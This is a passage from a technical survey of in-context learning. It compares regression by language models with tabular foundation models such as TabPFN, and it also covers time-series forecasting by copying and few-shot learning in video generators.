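where f\* is the best fixed rule. If the data follow y = 2x + 1 exactly, that rule makes no errors, so regret is just the sum of the learner's errors. Suppose one learner's errors shrink as 12, 6, 4, 3 and so on, while another is always off by 6:

| Prediction | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improving learner's error | 12 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 2.4 | 2 |
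| Improving learner's regret | 12 | 18 | 22 | 25 | 27.4 | 29.4 |
| Its regret per prediction | 12 | 9 | 7.3 | 6.3 | 5.5 | 4.9 |
| Constant learner's regret | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 | 30 | 36 |

The constant learner's regret grows linearly, while the improving learner's regret grows more and more slowly. If this continues, the improving learner's regret per prediction tends to zero, and its regret is called sub-linear.

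Vacareanu and colleagues fitted a straight line, a square-root curve and a logarithmic curve to each model's cumulative loss and classified the model by the best fit. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 had sub-linear curves on six of seven datasets, but Mistral 7B did on only one. This is good evidence that the stronger models improved with more examples, but weaker evidence that they would keep improving, because a learner whose errors shrink and then level off can look sub-linear over a short run. In a separate test, GPT-4 kept improving up to 500 examples.

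### Controls for memorised data

A language model may have seen Friedman's functions, and data generated from them, in pretraining. Vacareanu and colleagues drew fresh data every time and wrote five new formulas, on which Claude 3 Opus had the best average rank of any method. They also tried naming the dataset in the prompt, reasoning that this would help a model that had memorised the data. Claude 3 Opus's error on Friedman #2 was 5.4 with the name and 6.4 without, but none of the differences for any model remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Falcon 40B, whose developers have released its training data, could also do regression, though less well.

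The name test can't rule out a model that recognises a function from its numbers. Nafar, Venable and Kordjamshidi, in *Learning vs Retrieval* (2024), also object that familiar expressions closely approximate the new formulas. Their example is

y = x + 10 sin(5πx/100) + 10 cos(6πx/100)

for x between 0 and 100, which they treat as practically a straight line (in a rescaled form). But each wave moves the output by up to 10 in either direction, so a line misses a lot. Eight of the ten best methods on this dataset were language models, and they could not have beaten linear regression so clearly by fitting only a line.

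Random functions are a cleaner control because they have no formula to recognise. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (Akata, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) gave Qwen-3 models up to 49 noisy examples of random functions with one to four inputs. It compared the models with Gaussian-process regression, a statistical method that was given the family the functions came from. The models' errors generally approached those of the regression and were well below the errors from copying the nearest example's output.

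The second comparison proves little because, in the settings that Akata and colleagues report, the noise varies as much as the function, so always answering with the functions' overall average would do at least as well as copying. Approaching the Gaussian process is better evidence, but a model had little room to fall behind it, since even perfect knowledge of the function would reduce the error of that constant answer by only about 30%.

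### Recalling from names and fitting from data

Columns in real tables have names, and a name can tell a model a lot. A model that reads "mileage" and "used car price" can expect the price to fall as mileage rises before it sees any data. Nafar and colleagues designed four prompts to separate this recalled knowledge from a rule inferred from the examples:

| Prompt | What the model can use |
|---|---|
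| Real names, no examples, plus the output's mean and spread | Recalled knowledge |
| Examples labelled only "Feature 1", "Feature 2" and "Output" | A rule fitted to the numbers |
| Examples with real names | Both |
| Real names, but random numbers as outputs | Recalled knowledge, with misleading examples |

One study tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B on graduate admissions in India, US medical insurance costs and used-car prices. The prompts contained 0, 10, 30 or 100 examples and used one, two or three features.

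Random outputs gave the worst predictions, and adding more of them made the predictions even worse. The models were therefore using the outputs, unlike in the sentiment experiments of Min and colleagues, where random labels did little harm. Showing the real names generally improved predictions, most of all with 10 examples, but made little difference with 100. Using unrelated names with the same range of values, such as "married" in place of "smoker", was no better than hiding the names.

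To measure the benefit of names, Nafar and colleagues calculated the percentage by which they reduce the error of a prediction:

100 × (|yhidden − y| − |ynamed − y|) / |yhidden − y|

If a car sold for $20,000, and the model guesses $26,000 with hidden names and $23,000 with real ones, using the real names halves its error. The typical benefit was near zero for admissions, where the models also had little useful knowledge to recall. Their predictions from names alone were mostly no better than guessing the dataset's average.

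The separation isn't perfect, because numbers can also trigger recall. On the insurance and car data, extra unnamed features helped the language models more than they helped the statistical methods, and the improvement did not match how informative the features were. Nafar and colleagues suspect this happened because the models had seen these numbers in training, but they did not test that explanation directly.

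### Tests on models from 2025 and 2026

GPT-4 and Claude 3 are now several generations old. Ma, Chen and colleagues tested five newer models in *Variable names provide priors* (2026), using 20 real datasets with 4 to 30 features each, from nine scientific fields. They ran DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3.5-397B, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 without tools or extended reasoning. The table gives median R² with real variable names in the prompt. TabPFN is a model pretrained for tables, and XGBoost uses gradient boosting.

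| Examples | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five language models together | 0.346 | 0.547 | 0.745 | 0.849 | 0.865 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.417 | 0.609 | 0.806 | 0.863 | 0.917 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.177 | 0.436 | 0.684 | 0.754 | 0.767 |
| TabPFN | 0.015 | 0.236 | 0.657 | 0.825 | 0.908 |
| XGBoost, tuned | −0.008 | 0.250 | 0.677 | 0.773 | 0.865 |
| Random forest, tuned | −0.066 | 0.247 | 0.528 | 0.747 | 0.828 |

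With five examples, the statistical methods did about as well as guessing the average, and the language models did clearly better. Their lead also held on six datasets released after all five models' training cutoffs, so memorised data can't explain it.

Column names account for nearly all of the language models' lead when there are few examples. When Ma and colleagues hid the names, the models' R² with five examples fell to about zero, and from 25 examples onwards they did worse than TabPFN. Real names raised R² by 0.343 with five examples but by only 0.04 with 100. Attaching the names to the wrong columns reduced the five-example gain to 0.046, so knowing the general topic isn't enough. With names but no examples, R² was −0.335, so names alone aren't enough either.

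On ordinary data, names and examples usually point to the same rule, so their effects are hard to separate. Ma and colleagues therefore built tasks in which only the names could determine the right answer. For instance, a beam's deflection is proportional to 1/(width × depth³). If width and depth are equal in every example, cubing either one fits the examples equally well. But for a beam 100 wide and 200 deep, swapping the two in the formula makes the predicted deflection four times too large.

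They scored predictions from +1, for following the relation implied by the names, to −1, for following that relation with the two inputs swapped. The typical score was 0 when the inputs were unnamed and positive for every type of formula when they were named. Swapping the names reversed the sign of the score.

The researchers then replaced some of the five examples with ones that contradicted the names. With all five replaced, the score was −0.86 for unnamed inputs but only −0.24 for named ones, so the names still had some influence. A Bayesian formula described the shift well:

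p(relation implied by the names) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − kb)))

Here a is the strength of the prior, k is the number of contradicting examples, and b is the evidence in each one. Every contradicting example divides the odds by the same factor, as the flipped sentiment labels did in the earlier example. Ma and colleagues used prompts with 20 examples, fitting the formula to cases with up to five contradictions and then using it to predict cases with up to 20. It predicted well for four of the five models, but not for DeepSeek-V3.2, which gave the names almost no weight. Gemini 3 Flash gave them the most, which helps when the names are right and the data ambiguous, but makes the model slower to adjust when the data contradict them.

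### When examples displace a known formula

Examples can also make a model use its knowledge less, even when they agree with that knowledge. Jang, Park and colleagues, in *In-Context Examples Suppress Scientific Knowledge Recall in LLMs* (2026), gave GPT-5.2 problems that required it to recall a scientific formula and work out hidden quantities, and let it reason in writing. They then added ten solved cases generated by the same formula, showing only inputs and answers.

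In all five sciences, GPT-5.2 became less likely to derive its answer from the formula alone, by 6 to 20 percentage points. In one economics problem, it correctly calculated the quantity produced, but then estimated the consumers' gain by interpolating between two examples and got it wrong. Accuracy in economics fell from 88.3% to 72.7%. In geoscience it rose from 55.3% to 68.7%, because the model had often applied the right formula with the wrong conventions, and the examples helped correct this. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so that figure alone would have hidden both effects.

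### Many inputs, small models and cost

Most of the synthetic tests used no more than five inputs. On a test with ten inputs, only three of which affected the output, Claude 3 Opus did worse than both random forests and gradient boosting. Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini on a linear function of ten variables. In one version of the test, its mean absolute error was 0.77 with 20 examples and 0.78 with 500. Always predicting the average gave an error of 1.59, and TabPFN's error with 500 examples was 0.10. Garg and colleagues' small transformer handled linear functions of 20 variables after training on such functions, so the transformer design isn't the obstacle.

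GPT-4o-mini was also sensitive to details that should not matter. Replacing variable names such as "X0" with names such as "First_Variable" changed its error by 82% in one setting, although neither kind of name carries any information about the data. A benefit from meaningful names is therefore convincing only if it holds across many datasets and models, as it did for Ma and colleagues.

Weak models can be unusable for this task, and Nafar and colleagues dropped Mistral 7B because it performed so poorly. Newer small models do better, but in Akata and colleagues' tests, Qwen-3 with 8 billion weights still made larger errors than the 14-billion and 32-billion versions, which performed about equally well.

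Examples in the prompt also slow the model down, because it has to take them into account again for every prediction. In *RELISH* (2026), a study of regression with language models, including 128 examples made predictions about ten times slower than including none. By contrast, *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports prediction times of about half a second per 1,000 rows for a model built for tables. A language model that can run code could also fit an ordinary regression and apply it to every row, which would make more sense for a large table of numbers without meaningful column names. In-context regression is easiest to justify when there are only a few rows and the column names give the model useful information.

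## Models pretrained to fit tables and time series in one pass

A prior-data fitted network (PFN) is a transformer pretrained on many synthetic datasets to predict held-out labels. This trains it directly for regression, which general language models pick up as a by-product of training on text. To apply a PFN to a real problem, the user puts a whole training table into its context, along with the rows that need predictions. The network then predicts their labels without updating its weights.

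Samuel Müller and colleagues proposed prior-data fitted networks (PFNs) in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, and TabPFN, now developed by the company Prior Labs, applied the method to tables in 2022. PFNs are similar to the small transformers that Garg and colleagues trained on random linear functions, but a useful PFN needs far more varied training data because it has to handle any table it is given.

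### The training objective

Each training step has three parts:

1. Software draws a random data-generating process P from a large collection Π, the prior.
2. It uses P to generate a table D and one extra row, with inputs x and output y.
3. The network receives D and x and assigns a probability to every possible output. Training adjusts the weights to make the true y more probable.

Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *When Tabular Foundation Models Meet Strategic Tabular Data*, write the objective for any loss. With the negative logarithm of the probability as the loss, training minimises

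J(θ) = E[−log qθ(y | x, D)]

where θ stands for the weights, qθ is the network's prediction, and E averages over all the random draws.

Given a table D and a query x, the best network would output the posterior predictive distribution p(y | x, D). Many processes could have produced D, and they give different predictions for y. The distribution averages these predictions, weighting each process by its probability given D. The Bayesian account of language models uses the same weighted average over tasks.

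If training produced the table D over and over, the outputs that came with it would follow exactly this distribution. The average loss on those cases is

−Σy p log q = −Σy p log p + Σy p log(p/q)

The network can't affect the first term on the right. The second, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is never negative and is zero only when q equals p. A network therefore reaches the lowest possible loss by outputting the posterior predictive distribution for every table, even though training never calculates a posterior. A real PFN only approximates this, since its size and training are limited and it rarely sees the same table twice.

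The developers of a PFN specify its prior themselves, whereas researchers had to guess at the prior implicit in the web pages used to train language models.

### An example with three slopes

Suppose the prior contains only the lines y = x, y = 2x and y = 3x, all equally likely, and the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The training table has a single row, (1, 3). The three lines miss this point by 2, 1 and 0. The likelihood of a line that misses by r is proportional to exp(−r²/2), which gives 0.135, 0.607 and 1. Dividing each value by their sum gives posterior weights of about 0.08, 0.35 and 0.57.

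The average slope is therefore 2.5, and the prediction at x = 2 is about 5.0. Least squares, which doesn't use the prior, fits a slope of 3 and predicts 6. After ten identical observations, the Bayesian prediction would be 5.99.

For regression, TabPFN divides the range of outputs into fixed bins and gives each bin a probability. With four very wide bins, the ideal output at x = 2 would be:

| Output | Below 3 | 3 to 5 | 5 to 7 | Above 7 |
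|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 12% | 34% | 45% | 9% |

Real models use much narrower bins, and averaging over them gives a single predicted number. TabICLv2, a competing open model, instead predicts 999 quantiles. The first is the value that the output should have a 0.1% chance of falling below, the second is the value for a 0.2% chance, and so on up to 99.9%.

### Writing a prior for tables

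A prior for real tables is a program that generates artificial datasets. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical one. The program first picks the number of rows and columns, then draws a random graph of causes and effects, in which each node's values are a randomly chosen function of its parents' values. Some nodes become columns, one becomes the target, and others stay hidden. The program then turns some columns into categories and discards any dataset whose target is unpredictable.

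That last step makes pretraining more efficient, but Cheng and colleagues admit that it may make the model worse at noisy problems with weak signals, which are common in real data.

### From TabPFN to TabPFN-3.5

The first TabPFN could classify small tables of clean numbers. Later releases added regression, categories and missing values, and raised the recommended size:

| Release | Rows | Columns |
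|---|---|---|
| TabPFN, 2022 | 1,000 | 100 |
| TabPFN v2, 2025 | 10,000 | 500 |
| TabPFN-2.5, November 2025 | 50,000 | 2,000 |
| TabPFN-3, May 2026 | 1,000,000 | 200 |
| TabPFN-3.5, September 2026 | 1,000,000 | 6,000 |

TabPFN-3 could also take 2,000 columns if the table had no more than 100,000 rows.

Accuracy also rose. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) reports that TabPFN v2 was the first such model to beat tuned gradient-boosted trees on standard benchmarks. *TabPFN-2.5* (2025), also from Prior Labs, reports that its model matched AutoGluon 1.4, which had four hours to tune and combine many models, including TabPFN v2.

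TabPFN-3 scaled to a million rows by changing what the network stores. Versions 2 and 2.5 kept vectors for individual cells, or small groups of them, and applied attention along both rows and columns. The computation needed to compare rows grew with the number of columns times the square of the number of rows. TabPFN-3 first compresses each row into one vector, an approach taken from TabICL, so the number of columns no longer affects the computation needed to compare rows. The training rows attend to one another, and each query row attends to the training rows, so the software can process the training table once, save the results and reuse them for later queries.

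When TabPFN-3 classifies a row, its last step is an attention lookup in which the values are the labels of the training rows. The probability of a class is therefore the total attention weight on the training rows in that class. Prior Labs calls this soft nearest-neighbour retrieval.

### TabArena

TabArena is a benchmark of 51 real datasets, 38 for classification and 13 for regression, with between 748 and 150,000 rows. Its organisers chose them from 1,053 candidates. It ranks methods by Elo, the rating system used in chess. Two methods play a match on each test split, and the one with the lower error wins. The ratings R are set so that

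P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((RB − RA)/400))

A lead of 400 points means winning about 91% of the time. A random forest with default settings has a rating of 1,000 by definition.

Cheng and colleagues give the standings of 99 entries as of October 2026. These are some of them:

| Method | All 51 datasets | 13 regression datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | 1,957 | 2,395 |
| LimiX-2 | 1,948 | 2,269 |
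| TabPFN-3.5 | 1,859 | 2,144 |
| TabFM (Google) | 1,781 | 2,003 |
| Causilo | 1,780 | 2,039 |
| TabAbax | 1,676 | 2,024 |
| TabPFN-3 | 1,626 | 1,807 |
| LightGBM, tuned and combined | 1,411 | 1,515 |
| CatBoost, tuned and combined | 1,400 | 1,521 |
| XGBoost, tuned and combined | 1,359 | 1,444 |
| TabPFN v2 | 1,246 | 1,195 |

LightGBM, CatBoost and XGBoost build gradient-boosted trees, long the default choice for tabular data. The table shows the best entry for each, an ensemble of many tuned versions. The pretrained models still lead by a wide margin, even with default settings. By the formula, TabPFN-3.5 should beat the LightGBM ensemble on 93% of splits.

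The order at the top is much less certain. Kumo-Tabular's nine-point overall Elo lead over LimiX-2 amounts to winning 51% of the time, and the error bars on its rating run from about 100 points below to 160 above. The regression ratings are even less certain because they are based on only 13 datasets. Elo also reflects only how often a method wins, not by how much.

Boosted trees have one practical advantage, which is faster prediction once they are tuned. *TabPFN-3.5* reports that a single tuned CatBoost model predicted 1,000 new rows in 0.04 seconds, about ten times faster than TabPFN-3.5. However, tuning CatBoost took about 1,350 seconds per 1,000 training rows, while TabPFN-3.5 processed the same rows in under 2 seconds.

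### Entries that use extra computation

"One pass" is slightly generous even for the default models. TabPFN-3.5 makes eight predictions from differently permuted copies of the table and averages them.

Some entries do considerably more than a single pass. TabPFN-3.5-Thinking, which spends additional computation on each dataset by a method Prior Labs keeps secret, came first in the September comparison in *TabPFN-3.5*, with an Elo rating of 1,910 against 1,866 for the ordinary model. TabFM+, a system built on TabFM, had 1,823, and the latest AutoGluon, again with four hours for tuning, had 1,786. That comparison leaves out Kumo-Tabular and LimiX-2, and the October standings leave out the Thinking model. Elo ratings depend on which entries are compared, so the two lists can't be merged to find an overall winner.

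Ning, Biloš and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute for Tabular Foundation Models*, measured how much extra computation improves TabPFN-3's predictions. Averaging 32 predictions instead of eight reduced the error by only 0.6%. Averaging predictions from 96 different settings of the model increased the error by 3.7%. However, an ensemble built by repeatedly adding whichever of those settings helped most on held-out training data reduced the error by 2.4%, a gain of 67 Elo points.

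They also fine-tuned the model for each dataset by training a set of multipliers, which number about 0.02% as many as its weights. This gained 26 points, as much as fine-tuning all the weights. Doing both gained 93 points but took 253 GPU-hours on the benchmark, compared with 6.6 for training the multipliers alone.

### How much the prior matters

If a PFN's predictions combine the data with a prior, a better prior should improve them. Cheng and colleagues tested this by retraining TabICLv2 with the same architecture and a new data generator. The new generator used a wider range of functions and more realistic class frequencies, and no longer distorted the regression targets after computing them. The regression rating rose from 1,688 to 1,916, and changes to the architecture added another 108 points. For classification, the architecture changes contributed more, adding 64 points compared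 with 12 from the new prior.

The pretraining data may not need to contain anything like the real task. In *Understanding the Surprising Generalization Properties of Tabular Foundation Models*, Shaheen, Ma and colleagues (2026) pretrained small transformers on one real table each. Each training step used a random column as the target and a random subset of the other columns as inputs. A network trained only on a table of handwritten digits, with pixels as columns, could predict Californian house prices in context. Another, trained only on a table about colleges, performed nearly as well as a random forest across two benchmark suites.

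The number of columns in the pretraining table predicted success much better than the number of rows. More columns allow more choices of target and inputs, and therefore more tasks. A network restricted to five such choices did barely better than guessing. This agrees with experiments by Raventós and colleagues, in which a network adopted a general method only when trained on enough distinct functions.

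Shaheen and colleagues conclude that the Bayesian account is unsatisfactory, since digits are not a meaningful prior for house prices. They propose that the networks learn to retrieve similar rows and combine their labels. In one test, they gave 88 networks query rows that were exact copies of rows in the context. Networks that were better at recovering the copied label were also more accurate on new rows, with a correlation of 0.89. In another test, they forced attention to use a symmetric measure of similarity, which made it closer to a plain nearest-neighbour method. This helped networks trained on poor tables and barely reduced performance on a large collection of tables.

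The correlation is suggestive, but it could arise partly because a badly trained network does both tasks badly. Retrieval also doesn't fully explain regression. In the three-slope example, the only label in the table is 3, so any weighted average of labels predicts 3 at x = 2, but the Bayesian answer is 5. To predict 5, a network must use the inputs for more than measuring their similarity.

The two accounts are partly compatible, because the training objective specifies which predictions are best on the synthetic data, and retrieval is one mechanism that might approximate them. Retrieval may also work on tables the prior never covered, where the Bayesian argument gives no guarantee. Shaheen and colleagues acknowledge that networks with broader training could be doing approximate Bayesian inference. They also cite Christian Klötergens and colleagues, who found that current models' predictions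 for different columns are inconsistent with any single joint distribution. This finding rules out exact Bayesian inference but leaves approximate inference possible. The same is true of the results Falck and colleagues obtained for language models.

### Unfamiliar data and unreliable contexts

A PFN's errors are easiest to measure on problems where the true probabilities are known. Hu and Ghelichi (2026), in *Topological Signatures of Context-Level Reliability in TabPFN*, tested TabPFN v2 on artificial classification problems based on shapes such as circles and knots. They made the problems harder by warping the shapes and adding noise and irrelevant columns, without making the labels more ambiguous. For a warped circle with 6,667 training rows, the model disagreed with the best possible answer on 1.5% of points at the three easiest levels and 22.3% at the three hardest. The average gap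 between its confidence and the true probability grew from 2 to 24 percentage points. A user could not detect these errors from an ordinary prediction, but Hu and Ghelichi found that the model's internal representations broke into more fragments as the errors grew.

Predictions can also suffer when the new rows differ systematically from the training table. Lv and colleagues consider loan applicants who learn how a model scores them and adjust their reported income. In their tests, TabPFN's accuracy fell as more applicants did this. They also prove that some error remains however much data the model gets, in proportion to the share of tasks that the prior leaves out. The proof makes the strong assumption that the correct answers for those tasks differ by a fixed margin from the answers for every task in the prior, and the single-table experiments suggest that real networks can sometimes do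 better. Boosted trees trained on honest applications would face the same manipulation, but the remedy is specific to PFNs. Lv and colleagues simulate the manipulation and put the altered rows into the context as examples, which improves the predictions without retraining.

BeyondArena, a benchmark of 142 datasets, includes many shifts of this kind. In a grouped split, the test rows might come from a hospital absent from the training table, and in a temporal split they come from a later period. Pretrained models have a smaller lead over older methods on this benchmark. In October, Kumo-Tabular had 1,429 points and TabPFN-3.5 had 1,377, against 1,225 for the best tuned neural network trained separately on each dataset. According to *TabPFN-3.5*, separately trained networks still did best on grouped, temporal and very large tables, though TabPFN-3.5 matched them on grouped and temporal tables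 with up to 100,000 rows.

These results depend partly on the set-up. The benchmark normally removes the column that identifies the group. Putting it back for the TabPFN models moved TabPFN-3.5 from ninth to fourth place on grouped data.

Size also remains a constraint, because beyond about 128,000 rows, doubling the training table roughly quadruples TabPFN-3.5's running time. Ning and colleagues tested choosing a subset of rows for the context and found that picking the rows TabPFN-3 attended to most could be better or worse than picking at random, depending on the dataset. Adding synthetic rows brought no consistent benefit. The model uses every row in the context as evidence, so Cheng and colleagues warn that mislabelled or corrupted rows can silently degrade predictions.

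### Scoring a whole distribution

TabArena and similar benchmarks score regression mainly by the error of a single predicted number. In *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models*, Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel (2026) object that this ignores most of what these models output.

Suppose an outcome is equally likely to be 0 or 10. One model predicts exactly 5, and another gives 0 and 10 a probability of 50% each. Both have a mean of 5, so their squared errors are identical, but the first describes something that never happens. The continuous ranked probability score can tell them apart:

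CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz

F(z) is the predicted probability that the outcome is at most z, and 1[z ≥ y] is 1 if z is at least the actual outcome y and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. The first model scores 5 whichever outcome occurs. For the second, F is 0.5 between 0 and 10, so its score is 10 × 0.25 = 2.5.

This is a proper scoring rule, meaning no forecast has a better expected score than the true distribution. It rewards calibration, where outcomes occur as often as predicted, and sharpness, where the distribution is no wider than necessary. Other proper rules, including the log-probability used in training, can rank models differently on finite data. Landsgesell and colleagues also found that fine-tuning with different rules produced models with different strengths, so the choice of rule should depend on which errors matter most.

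On ScoringBench, which applies such rules to 101 regression datasets, TabPFN-3.5 had the best average rank on CRPS among 53 methods. It beat TabPFN-3 on 85 of the datasets, though the median improvement was only 1.3%.

### Forecasting a series from its own past

Software turns a time series into a table so that TabPFN can forecast it. Each past moment becomes a row, with features such as the day of the week or the position in a seasonal cycle, and the observed value as the target. Future moments become the query rows. TabPFN-3.5 came sixth of 29 methods on fev-bench, a set of 100 forecasting tasks, without special training on time series. The five entries ahead of it were TimesFM-3, two versions of Chronos-2, TiRex-2 and Toto-2.0, all pretrained specifically for forecasting.

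Specialised time-series models usually take the past values directly as input. The context contains no labelled pairs, so this is in-context learning only in the broad sense. Each earlier stretch of the series still works as a kind of example, because the context shows the values that followed it.

A very simple method exploits the same fact. It takes the last few values, finds the most similar earlier stretch in the context, and copies whatever followed. If the series is

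1, 4, 9, 3, 1, 5, 8, 2, 1, 4

and the method compares the last two values, it finds "1, 4" at the start and forecasts 9, 3, 1, 5. An induction head does this with tokens, except that it looks for an exact match.

Yuanzhao Zhang and William Gilpin tested this copying method in *Context parroting* (2025) on physical systems, including chaotic equations, turbulence, coupled oscillators and electrocardiograms. It predicted them more accurately than the leading pretrained time-series models of the time, with a tiny fraction of the computation. The large models often seemed to be copying as well. When they weren't, they failed in characteristic ways, such as drifting towards the average of the series.

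Copying does well here because the same state of a deterministic system always leads to the same future. If the system has been in nearly its present state before, what followed the earlier state is a good forecast until the difference between the two states grows too large. In a chaotic system, this difference grows exponentially. If it starts at 1% of the error you can tolerate and doubles every second, the forecast stays within that tolerance for about 6.6 seconds.

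A longer context improves forecasts because it tends to contain a closer match to the current state. For a system whose states fill a d-dimensional set, the distance to the closest match among L past states shrinks roughly as L^(−1/d). Doubling the context therefore extends the useful forecast by about 1/d of the time an error takes to double, which is half that time when d is 2 and a fifth when d is 5. Zhang and Gilpin use this kind of argument to explain why forecasts improve with context length at different rates for different systems.

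An accurate forecast of a chaotic system is therefore weak evidence that a model has inferred the system's equations. The model has used information found only in its context, but it may just be copying what the system did earlier. Stronger tests would start from states far from any in the context, or change the system partway through, because copying fails in both cases.

Benchmarks of ordinary series need a similar control. Scores on fev-bench measure improvement over Seasonal Naive, a baseline that repeats the value from the same point in the previous season. This is a cruder form of copying than searching for the closest match, so a model can beat the baseline while doing little more than copying well.

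## Images, video, sound and robot control

TabPFN and the specialised forecasting models learn from their context because their developers trained them to, so their success is weak evidence that in-context learning arises regardless of the kind of data. Stronger evidence would come from a model built for another purpose, such as making attractive videos, and used exactly as released, if it did a new task better after seeing a few solved examples.

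The output of a visual task is often hard to describe in words, so an example may help just by showing which colours to use. That would be task recognition rather than task learning. A convincing test of learning would use an invented rule, keep the written instructions the same however many examples are given, and include a control in which inputs and outputs don't match. Most experiments so far meet only some of these conditions.

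### Scrambled colours in video models

Hochlehnert, Wiedemer and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave examples to two off-the-shelf video generators, Google's Gemini Omni 1.1 and ByteDance's Seedance 2.5, in *Video models are in-context learners* (2026). Both generators create or edit short clips from a text prompt and accept pictures and other clips as references. Earlier image and video generators needed extra trained parts, special pretraining or other modifications to learn from examples.

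The main test was an invented colour transformation. A pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, r, g and b, each from 0 to 255. The new values are

r′ = 255 − b

g′ = g

b′ = (r + 128) mod 256

where "mod 256" means that counting starts again at 0 after 255. A leaf-green pixel with the values (60, 140, 40) becomes (215, 140, 188), which is pink.

The researchers applied this rule to 50 nature photographs and asked the models to do the same. The prompt always described the rule in words, so any improvement had to come from the examples, which showed other photographs before and after the change. They scored each answer by

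error = 100 × MSE(answer, target) / MSE(original, target)

where MSE is the mean squared difference between two pictures' colour values. Returning the photograph unchanged, the "no-op" baseline, scores 100%, and an answer further from the target than the original scores more than 100%.

With no examples, Omni 1.1 did no better than this baseline. One example lowered its error, and further examples lowered it more slowly. In a fitted curve, each doubling of the number of examples reduced the error by 5.9%, so going from one example to ten would remove about 18% of the error left after the first.

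A video prompt can arrange its examples in more ways than a language model's prompt, which is a single sequence of tokens. The examples can be separate files, panels in a grid or successive parts of one clip. The model can answer by editing the query, filling in a yellow region, extending a clip or generating a new one. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested Omni 1.1 on 32 combinations of these options. With still photographs, results were better with one example than with none in 31 of the 32 combinations, and better with four than with one in 28. With moving clips, four examples gave better results than one in only 20.

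The benefit is therefore not specific to one prompt, but much of it may come from recognizing the task rather than learning it. Showing only an example's output helped almost as much as showing both input and output. An output alone can't reveal the rule, but it can show that leaves should end up pink. The model may have copied that palette, or the picture may have helped it interpret the written rule. The researchers acknowledge that a drop in error alone can't distinguish recognition from learning. Mismatched pairs, like the random labels that Min and colleagues used with text, would be a useful control.

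For comparison, the models also converted photographs to greyscale, a task they had almost certainly encountered in training. Omni 1.1's error without examples was much lower on this task, and adding examples did not help.

### Vision and reasoning tasks

Hochlehnert and colleagues then tested both generators on eight other tasks. In the surface-normal task, the model recolours a film so that each pixel's colour shows which direction the surface there faces. The prompt did not say which colour meant which direction, so the model could learn the code only from examples.

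Omni 1.1's average error with no examples was 72.4°. To find out how much of this came from using a different colour code, the researchers rotated all the predicted directions in each clip by the single angle that fitted best. This reduced the error to 55.3°. With one example, the corrected error fell to 47.0°, and with five it fell only to 46.1°. Seedance 2.5's fell from 60.9° with no examples to 49.3° with five. The examples therefore improved the predicted shapes as well as conveying the code. Both models were still poor at the task, given that treating the untouched film as the answer gives a corrected error of 57.2°.

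Specialised models do far better on the vision tasks:

| Task and measure | Video model | No examples | With examples | Specialised models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface normals, corrected error | Omni 1.1 | 55.3° | 46.1° (five) | About 13° to 25°, uncorrected |
| Surface normals, corrected error | Seedance 2.5 | 60.9° | 49.3° (five) | About 13° to 25°, uncorrected |
| Marking body joints, share missed or misplaced | Omni 1.1 | 62% | 49% (five) | Below 10% |
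| Tracking objects, segmentation error | Omni 1.1 | 83.2% | 61.8% (one) | 9% to 11% |
| Tracking objects, segmentation error | Seedance 2.5 | 83.5% | 50.8% (one) | 9% to 11% |

The specialised figures for surface normals and joints come from other benchmarks, so those comparisons are rough.

The object-tracking result is in-context learning only in the broad sense. The example was the correct colouring of the query clip's own first frame, so it identified the objects to follow and supplied part of the answer. Both models did more than copy that frame, since repeating it throughout the clip gives an error of 77.3%.

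Examples helped less with estimating depth. The written prompt for that task already described the colour code, from dark purple for near objects to bright yellow for far ones, so the examples added less information.

"Off the shelf" also needs some qualification. The prompt for surface normals asked for a video "in the style of" the example, and both products offer matching a reference picture as a feature. Their developers presumably trained them to make one picture resemble another, even if nobody trained them to draw surface normals.

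The four reasoning tasks depend less on style. In one, the model animates a grid of blue and white cells over seven steps, following a rule such as turning a cell blue if the cell diagonally up and to the left was blue in the previous step. The researchers made these grids from scratch, and the prompt included the exact rule. Both models still did better with examples, and Omni 1.1 improved gradually with more examples, which looks more like task learning. But on a set of 50 visual puzzles, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

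### When examples interfere with one another

On the reasoning tasks, error often fell at first and then rose as more examples were added. In a task where a ball rolls past obstacles into one of three containers, error was lowest with two or three examples. In other tasks, Seedance 2.5's error began to rise after the first example.

Hochlehnert and colleagues offer two explanations. First, the models sometimes mixed scenery or movements from several examples into one answer. Second, in the ball and maze tasks, the examples and the query were panels in a single frame, so five examples left the query only a sixth of the picture. Lost resolution can't be the only cause, though, because the cell-grid task supplied each example as a separate file and Seedance 2.5 still got worse there after one example.

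Some of the apparent harm may come from the scoring. The ball task had two versions, a plain sketch with a white ball and a realistic scene with a red one. Sketched examples reduced errors on realistic queries, but realistic examples increased errors on sketched queries, possibly because Omni 1.1 repainted the white ball red. The scoring program searched for a white ball, so it would have marked the answer wrong even if the ball landed in the right container.

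### Examples and repeated attempts

A user can also generate several answers and keep the best, a method called best-of-N sampling. On the colour task, Hochlehnert and colleagues found that extra attempts helped more when the prompt contained more examples. They fitted the error after N attempts with a curve proportional to N^(−b), and b grew with the number of examples. Ten attempts would reduce the error by 21% if b were 0.1 and by 37% if it were 0.2.

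The researchers chose the best attempt by comparing each one with the correct answer. A real user doesn't have the correct answer and would need another way to choose, so these figures are an upper limit. Generated video costs $9.64 per minute with Omni 1.1 and $40.82 with Seedance 2.5, so repeated attempts are expensive.

### Image examples that lower accuracy

Among models that read pictures and write text, Flamingo (2022) was an early success at learning from examples. It fed visual information into a frozen language model through additional attention layers, and it could take on new tasks from a few pictures with accompanying text. A later model, Otter, was trained directly on such examples. Researchers have since disagreed about whether more examples help, finding that some closed models improve steadily while open ones stagnate or get worse.

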